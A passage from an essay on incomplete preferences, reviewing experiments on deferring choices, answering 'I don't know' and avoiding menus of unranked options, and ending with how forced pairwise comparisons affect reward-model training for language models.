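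As with the headsets, only one menu counted at the end. Participants who had selected some of its pairs could take any of those and keep all their cash, but they lost some of the cash if they switched to a pair they had left out. Participants who had selected every pair received one at random, which was risky for anyone who preferred some pairs to others. Those who had deferred now had to choose.

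In the group that could defer, 51% did so at least once, and people deferred on about 7% of menus. Gerasimou compared each person's answers with three models. In the first, a person has a complete ranking and chooses the best options. In the second, a person follows Sen's rule and chooses every unbeaten option. In the third, a person chooses a best option if there is one and otherwise defers. The table counts people whose answers differed from a model's in no more than about five of 50 decisions. People who fit the complete ranking and another model equally well were counted under the complete ranking.

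| Group | Complete ranking | Sen's rule, incomplete ranking | Best option or defer, incomplete ranking | No close fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had to choose (138 people) | 61 | 16 | 0 | 61 |
| Could defer (135 people) | 30 | 7 | 37 | 61 |

An incomplete ranking was the best fit for about a third of the people who could defer choosing and 12% of those who couldn't. A complete ranking fitted 22% of the first group and 44% of the second. So forcing people to choose can make their rankings look more complete than they are.

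Among people with incomplete rankings who could defer, those who insisted on a best option outnumbered those who followed Sen's rule by five to one. Sen's rule is therefore a poor prediction of what people do when deferring is cheap. The result doesn't bear on whether the rule is correct, since people can decline an option that they could have justified taking. People who deferred learned nothing new by waiting, so those who still couldn't rank the pairs at the end gained nothing from paying the fee.

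To check whether the third model fitted only because it allows so many patterns, Gerasimou simulated people who deferred on the same menus as each of the 37 but otherwise chose at random. The model fitted the real people much better. The classification of individuals is less reliable, since only 15 of the 74 people with a close fit in the deferral group matched the same model in both halves of their answers and overall. Seventeen moved from an incomplete ranking to a complete one, and eight moved the other way. Some of the seventeen may have had rankings that were only tentatively incomplete, in Sen's sense, and completed them after a little more thought.

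### Saying "I don't know"

In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) asked 639 people directly how they ranked pairs of gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble, for example, paid $2 if the word was a verb and $14 if it wasn't. People could rank either gamble higher, rank the two the same, or say they didn't know how they ranked them.

The payments gave people a reason to be honest about this. Nielsen and Rigotti told them that an algorithm would estimate their tastes from their answers and pick a gamble for them from a different pair. It would ignore any question they had answered with "I don't know". A guess could lead it to pick a gamble they didn't want.

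Although 39% of participants said at least once that they didn't know, this was the answer in only about 3% of all comparisons. Those who gave it did so about three times in 50 questions on average. Participants seemed to distinguish not knowing from a tie. When the two gambles were identical, 93% ranked them the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. They also tended to call gambles equal when the payoffs were similar, and to say they didn't know when the payoffs were further apart. This fits the standard philosophical examples, in which the options people can't rank are very different.

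Doubts about the odds explained little of people's inability to rank gambles. Among people who were sure how likely a verb was, 36% had at least one pair they couldn't rank, compared with 43% of those who were unsure. When Nielsen and Rigotti gave new participants the exact probability, 37% had at least one such pair. They conclude that most people who couldn't rank two gambles were unsure of their own tastes, such as how much risk they were willing to take.

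"I don't know" can also mean that someone hasn't finished thinking. Another 200 people compared gambles whose payoffs were partly hidden or written as awkward formulas. This time 76% answered "I don't know" at least once, and about half did so for the formulas. Someone who gives that answer to avoid the arithmetic has left the pair unranked only tentatively, since they might rank it after doing the calculation.

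The original participants also answered every question without being offered a tie or "I don't know". When they strictly preferred one gamble with those answers available, they chose the other gamble without them 14% of the time, and 95% of people did this at least once. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that these reversals reveal unranked pairs that people hadn't noticed. They also found that the questions with the most reversals were the ones on which other people most often said they didn't know. But a difficult question would produce more mistakes as well as more doubt, so the 39% who said they didn't know are better evidence of unranked options than the 95% who reversed a choice.

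Other experiments let people leave the choice to chance, which is still a way of deciding. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, offered a gamble with known odds, a gamble with unknown odds, or a random draw between the two. About half the participants behaved as a model of incomplete preferences predicts. But people may also choose the random draw as a hedge. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, therefore tested which choices broad classes of complete preferences could explain. They found that even flexible models of complete preferences often couldn't explain choices that break the standard theory. They attribute deliberate randomising to indifference and hedging as well as to unranked options.

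### Other reasons for putting off a choice

People in Gerasimou's experiment put off choosing less often when the menu was larger. We would expect the opposite if the main cause had been the tiring length of some menus, which can make someone put off choosing even if they could rank every option. The table compares the actual deferral rate for each menu size with how often a menu of that size would have no best option under two hypothetical rankings of the six pairs of gift cards.

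| | Two options | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menus on which people deferred | 12% | 7% | 4% |
| Menus with no best option, if only the top two pairs are unranked | 7% | 20% | 40% |
| Menus with no best option, if one pair is a clear favourite and the other five are unranked | 67% | 50% | 33% |

Unranked options can therefore produce either trend. We would expect a falling rate if people know their favourite but can't rank the rest, because a larger menu is more likely to include the favourite. But the menus had at most four options, so people might still put off choosing when they face dozens.

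Laziness is harder to rule out. In the second headset experiment, only one menu in 26 counted and only one person in four won anything, so deferring once cost about half a penny on average. Many people would pay that to skip a dull question. But people who deferred in the gift-card experiment don't seem to have been rushing. On menus of four, they took nearly 13 seconds on average to defer, compared with 9 seconds to select a single pair.

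Temperament may matter too. In the headset experiments, people who deferred scored higher on a questionnaire measuring indecisiveness than those who never did. Indecisive people may have more unranked options, or they may rank their options but lack the confidence to act. In the forced group, indecisive people were more likely to make inconsistent choices, which fits the first explanation better but is compatible with both.

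### Avoiding menus with unranked options

A person may dislike choosing between unranked options so much that they would rather have fewer options. Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde model this in *On the aversion to incomplete preferences* (2020) by asking how a new option changes the value of a menu.

They describe two forms of the aversion. In the intrinsic form, any unranked pair involving the new option makes the menu worse. In the instrumental form, the new option makes the menu worse only if it is a serious candidate, meaning that nothing on the menu beats it and it beats none of the unbeaten options. Suppose a vegetarian can order a vegetable dish or chicken, and the restaurant adds turkey. The vegetarian can't rank turkey against chicken but would never order either. Adding turkey makes the menu worse under the intrinsic form but leaves it as good as before under the instrumental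 form. Under the instrumental form, the menu would get worse if the restaurant added a second vegetable dish that the vegetarian couldn't rank against the first. The intrinsic form makes more sense when someone has to rank the whole list, as when filling several jobs from one group of applicants.

The model differs from other models in which people prefer small menus. The next table shows the typical pattern for each model, where x and y are options and the person compares menus before choosing an option from one of them.

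| Why the size of the menu matters | Typical ranking of the menus |
|---|---|
| Fear of regretting a choice, or temptation by y | x alone is better than both, and both are better than y alone |
| Aversion to unranked options | x alone and y alone are each better than both |
| Wish to keep options open | both are at least as good as either one alone |

A town with this aversion would rather have either plan A or plan B alone than have to choose between them. Arlegi and colleagues think Sophie would have preferred not to choose between her children, and that neither regret nor a dislike of clutter explains this well. Someone who merely dislikes the effort of thinking might also prefer having either option alone, but more thought would eventually settle that person's choice. In this model, the options stay unranked however long the person thinks.

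People can have this aversion and still want to keep their options open. Someone who expects to be able to rank two options later, a case Sen calls tentative incompleteness, has a reason to keep both. If they know they will never be able to rank them, which Sen calls assertive incompleteness, they lack that reason and may prefer that someone else remove one.

The model starts only from strict preference, so it fails to distinguish two equally good options from two unranked ones. It therefore implies that adding an exact copy of plan A would make the town's menu worse, even though the town could easily choose either copy. The model is also purely formal, and the experiments on deferral didn't test which menus people would rather face, so neither shows how common the aversion is.

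### Forced comparisons in the training of AI systems

Forced choices matter outside the laboratory because developers use them to train large language models. They show a person two answers from the model and ask which is better. They use many such comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. They then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

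In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) object that the person usually can't say that the two answers are incomparable. If she sees the same pair twice, she may pick at random each time and reverse her choice. A system that assumes she has a complete ranking will treat the reversal as a mistake.

In the small-improvement case, a person always picks A+ over A, which is slightly worse, but picks at random between A and B and between A+ and B. A system might model her choices with a single score for each answer and more frequent errors when two scores are close. Her even splits would then suggest that A, A+ and B all have the same score. But she never hesitates between A and A+, so no set of scores fits her choices, even though she has made no mistake.

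Benavoli and colleagues connect this with a result about an AI assistant that can act, do nothing, or leave the decision to a person whose values it is still learning. The assistant always accepts supervision from a fully rational person, but it accepts supervision from an error-prone person only if it accounts for its own uncertainty about what she wants. A system that mistakes unranked options for errors would therefore treat a rational person as a less reliable supervisor than she is. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that such systems should not assume that people's preferences are complete.

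The argument depends on people choosing afresh each time. People may look perfectly consistent if they always take the first answer on the screen, stick to an earlier pick they remember, or have committed to one option in Chang's sense. The system would then make a different mistake by learning a strict preference that they don't have.

The experiments give the argument partial support. Nielsen and Rigotti found that people violated transitivity far more often when forced to choose, and that ties and unranked pairs could explain about a third of these violations. The rest may be ordinary mistakes, so a system designed as if people never err would also misinterpret their choices. Nielsen and Rigotti think forced choices are still a fairly good guide to people's tastes in simple experiments, where unranked pairs are uncommon. Two long answers to a difficult question are harder to compare than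 two simple gambles, so the share of unranked pairs may well be higher among such answers.

Developers could give people the option "I can't rank these", much as Costa-Gomes and colleagues recommend for surveys. But some people would choose that option because they hadn't read both texts carefully, as some participants probably did when the payoffs were awkward formulas. To find out which pairs people really couldn't rank, developers could give them more time and then slightly improve one of the texts. If they still couldn't rank the pair, the two texts were probably not just tied.
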